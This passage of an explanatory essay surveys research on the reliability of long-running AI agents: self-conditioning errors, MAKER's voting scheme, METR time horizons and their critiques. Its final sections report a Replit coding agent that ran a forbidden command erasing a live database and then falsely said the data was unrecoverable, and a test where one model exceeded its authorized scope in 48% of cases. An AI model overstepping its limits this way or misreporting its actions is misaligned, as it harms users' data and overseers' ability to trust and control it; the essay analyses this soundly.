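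The effect disappeared in "thinking" models, which reinforcement learning has trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. With thinking switched on, the accuracy of Qwen3 models on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may make a model aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation, or that earlier turns may influence the model less because the software removes its old reasoning from the text. Hiding older turns also helped models without thinking, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on those turns. Telling a model to check its previous answers didn't fully solve the problem.

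The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in one reply while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, no model they tested got beyond six. These scores are from 2025, and OpenAI alone has since released several stronger models.

Because adding numbers is much simpler than running a business or repairing a program, Sinha and colleagues also read through recorded failures from three more realistic agent tests. They judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. In one shopping task, for example, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These percentages depend on their judgment, and nobody reran the tasks with the mistakes removed to see whether the agents would have succeeded.

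### A million steps without an error

Two months after that study, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reported a result that seems to contradict it. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made all of them correctly.

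The model, GPT-4.1 mini, was small and had no special reasoning ability. The reliability came from the way the system used it:

1. Ask the model for a single move. Give it only the strategy, the present position of the disks and the previous move.
2. Discard any reply that is too long or in the wrong format, because such replies are more likely to be wrong.
3. Keep asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
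4. Make that move, and pass the new position to the next call.

If the model is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, a vote with a required lead of k picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Suppose the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong. Without voting, it would make about 1,000 errors in the whole puzzle. Requiring a three-vote lead cuts the chance of a wrong move to about one in a billion, and the chance of any error in the puzzle to about one in 1,000. Even a model that got one move in ten wrong would need a lead of only eight votes for a better than 95% chance of a perfect solution. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per step.

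Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. If the model is right 40% of the time on a move and gives the same wrong answer otherwise, voting until one answer leads by three picks the right move only 23% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues saw signs of such shared errors. The first two answers were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would explain, and one move took 18 rounds. Discarding suspect replies reduced these shared errors. Using different models might also help. Chen and colleagues cite research on monitoring AI systems in which three different monitors detected problems 2.4 times as well as three copies of the same one, using the same amount of computation.

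MAKER avoids self-conditioning because no prompt includes the earlier answers. It can leave them out because the position of the disks has the Markov property and fits into a short prompt. The strategy is also known in advance, every move has one right answer, and the system can compare answers by exact match. MAKER turns a sequential task into a million separate predictions, each of which takes effect only after the vote. An agent could also choose an email by voting, but it couldn't fit the whole state of a company into each prompt, and there may be several good emails or none.

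Meyerson and colleagues say the main open question is whether important tasks can be divided into such small steps. If so, they expect safety benefits, because each call would have very little information or control. But checking steps one at a time can miss harm that comes from their combination. For example, copying a customer list to a folder and later sharing that folder with a supplier may each look routine when checked separately.

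### Steady decline or sudden collapse

Chen and colleagues conclude that agents' failures are often all-or-nothing, rather than a gradual decline as small errors add up over a longer task. Their clearest example is Vending-Bench, a test from early 2025 in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a run that can exceed 20 million tokens. The better models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went off course and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with how full the model's context window was.

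Other studies in the survey contradict the idea of a constant error rate. In one, the records of coding agents showed measurable signs of trouble before the agents failed. In another, failures were concentrated in the stage after the agent had found the right part of the program to change. According to the survey, no general theory explains these results or predicts which runs will collapse. One person classified the papers by keyword and similar rules, so the survey is useful for the individual studies it describes, not for its counts of them.

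Sudden collapse is harder to find in tests than steady decline. If an agent goes badly wrong in one run in 50, a test of 20 runs has a 67% chance of containing no such run, however many steps the test covers. A steady decline would show in all 20. But if warning signs reliably come before a collapse, a monitor could stop the agent in time, which would be impossible if errors occurred at random.

### METR's time horizons

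The best-known measure of how well agents handle long tasks is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the time horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. It also differs from the horizon T, which counts steps.

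To find the horizon, METR runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that gives the chance of success for each task length. The estimates have risen quickly. The first two rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the third comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
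| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

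Horizons are much shorter at 80% success than at 50%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is a work week and its curve has the same shape as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon is about 7 hours.

GPT-5's two figures also imply little about high reliability. METR fits a logistic curve in which each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by the same factor. Extending the curve through GPT-5's two points gives a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds. If errors occurred independently at a constant rate, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes and a 99% horizon of 2 minutes. GPT-5 therefore failed more often on short tasks than that formula predicts, possibly because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours,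 METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. Its January set had 228 tasks. Even one success on each of 228 independent tasks would only put the failure rate below 1.3%, by the rule of three.

METR also notes that most of its tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, that they are self-contained with results a program can check, and that agents do worse on messier work. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. In May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according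 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Outside analysts have questioned the exact figures more than the trend. ErnestScribbler's (2026) *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Fithian's (2026) statistical reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

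The gap between tests and daily work may be larger than any of these corrections. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-based estimates with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those the companies observed. With a ratio of 33, an estimated horizon of 8 hours would correspond to about 15 minutes in the company's work. Naam is arguing against forecasts of very rapid progress. The companies' tasks also differ from METR's, so the ratios don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

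None of these numbers is close to a safety guarantee. An agent with an 80% success rate that does five tasks a day fails about once a day. More fundamentally, a time horizon is based on how often an agent completes tasks, not how often it causes harm. An agent may fail a task without changing anything, or complete one while deleting something the test doesn't check.

### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it ran a command that erased the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored, but he recovered it with Replit's rollback feature. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad,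 called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

The incident shows why it matters that the state lies outside the text. The harm depended on which database the command was connected to. Developers routinely erase and rebuild test databases, and the command may look much the same when run on a live one, so a reviewer who saw only the agent's words could have approved it.

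It also shows that whether an action leads into a trap can depend on the environment. The deletion led to some lost time and worry because there was a working backup, but without one the same command would have destroyed the data permanently. A rule that allows only reversible actions, like Moldovan and Abbeel's, would have needed correct information about the backup, and the agent's statement about it was false. If Lemkin had believed that statement, the loss might have become permanent.

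Lemkin's instruction was part of the text, so it could make the deletion less likely but couldn't prevent it. Separate databases work more like a shield, because an agent with access only to the development copy can't erase the live one, whatever text it produces. This works because the rule is simple and the agent doesn't need the live data to write code. An agent that has to update customer records needs access to them, and a rule that separates good updates from bad ones is much harder to write.

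The incident is weaker evidence for other difficulties. A single command did the damage, so the incident doesn't show small errors building up over many steps. Lemkin had complained earlier that the agent was making up data, and those errors may have made later ones more likely, but nobody tested this by rerunning the conversation without them, as Sinha and colleagues did with their running totals. Nothing published about the case shows that the agent was seeking reward or planning ahead. This kind of harm also isn't unique to agents. A chatbot could have suggested the same command and a hurried programmer could have run it, though the programmer would have had a chance to notice the mistake first.

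One incident also doesn't show how often such incidents happen. A different incident, involving the AI platform Hugging Face, has since prompted OpenAI to build a test of whether a model exceeds its authorized scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra*. That is a large improvement, but by the rule of three, even 300 independent cases without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million similar tasks.
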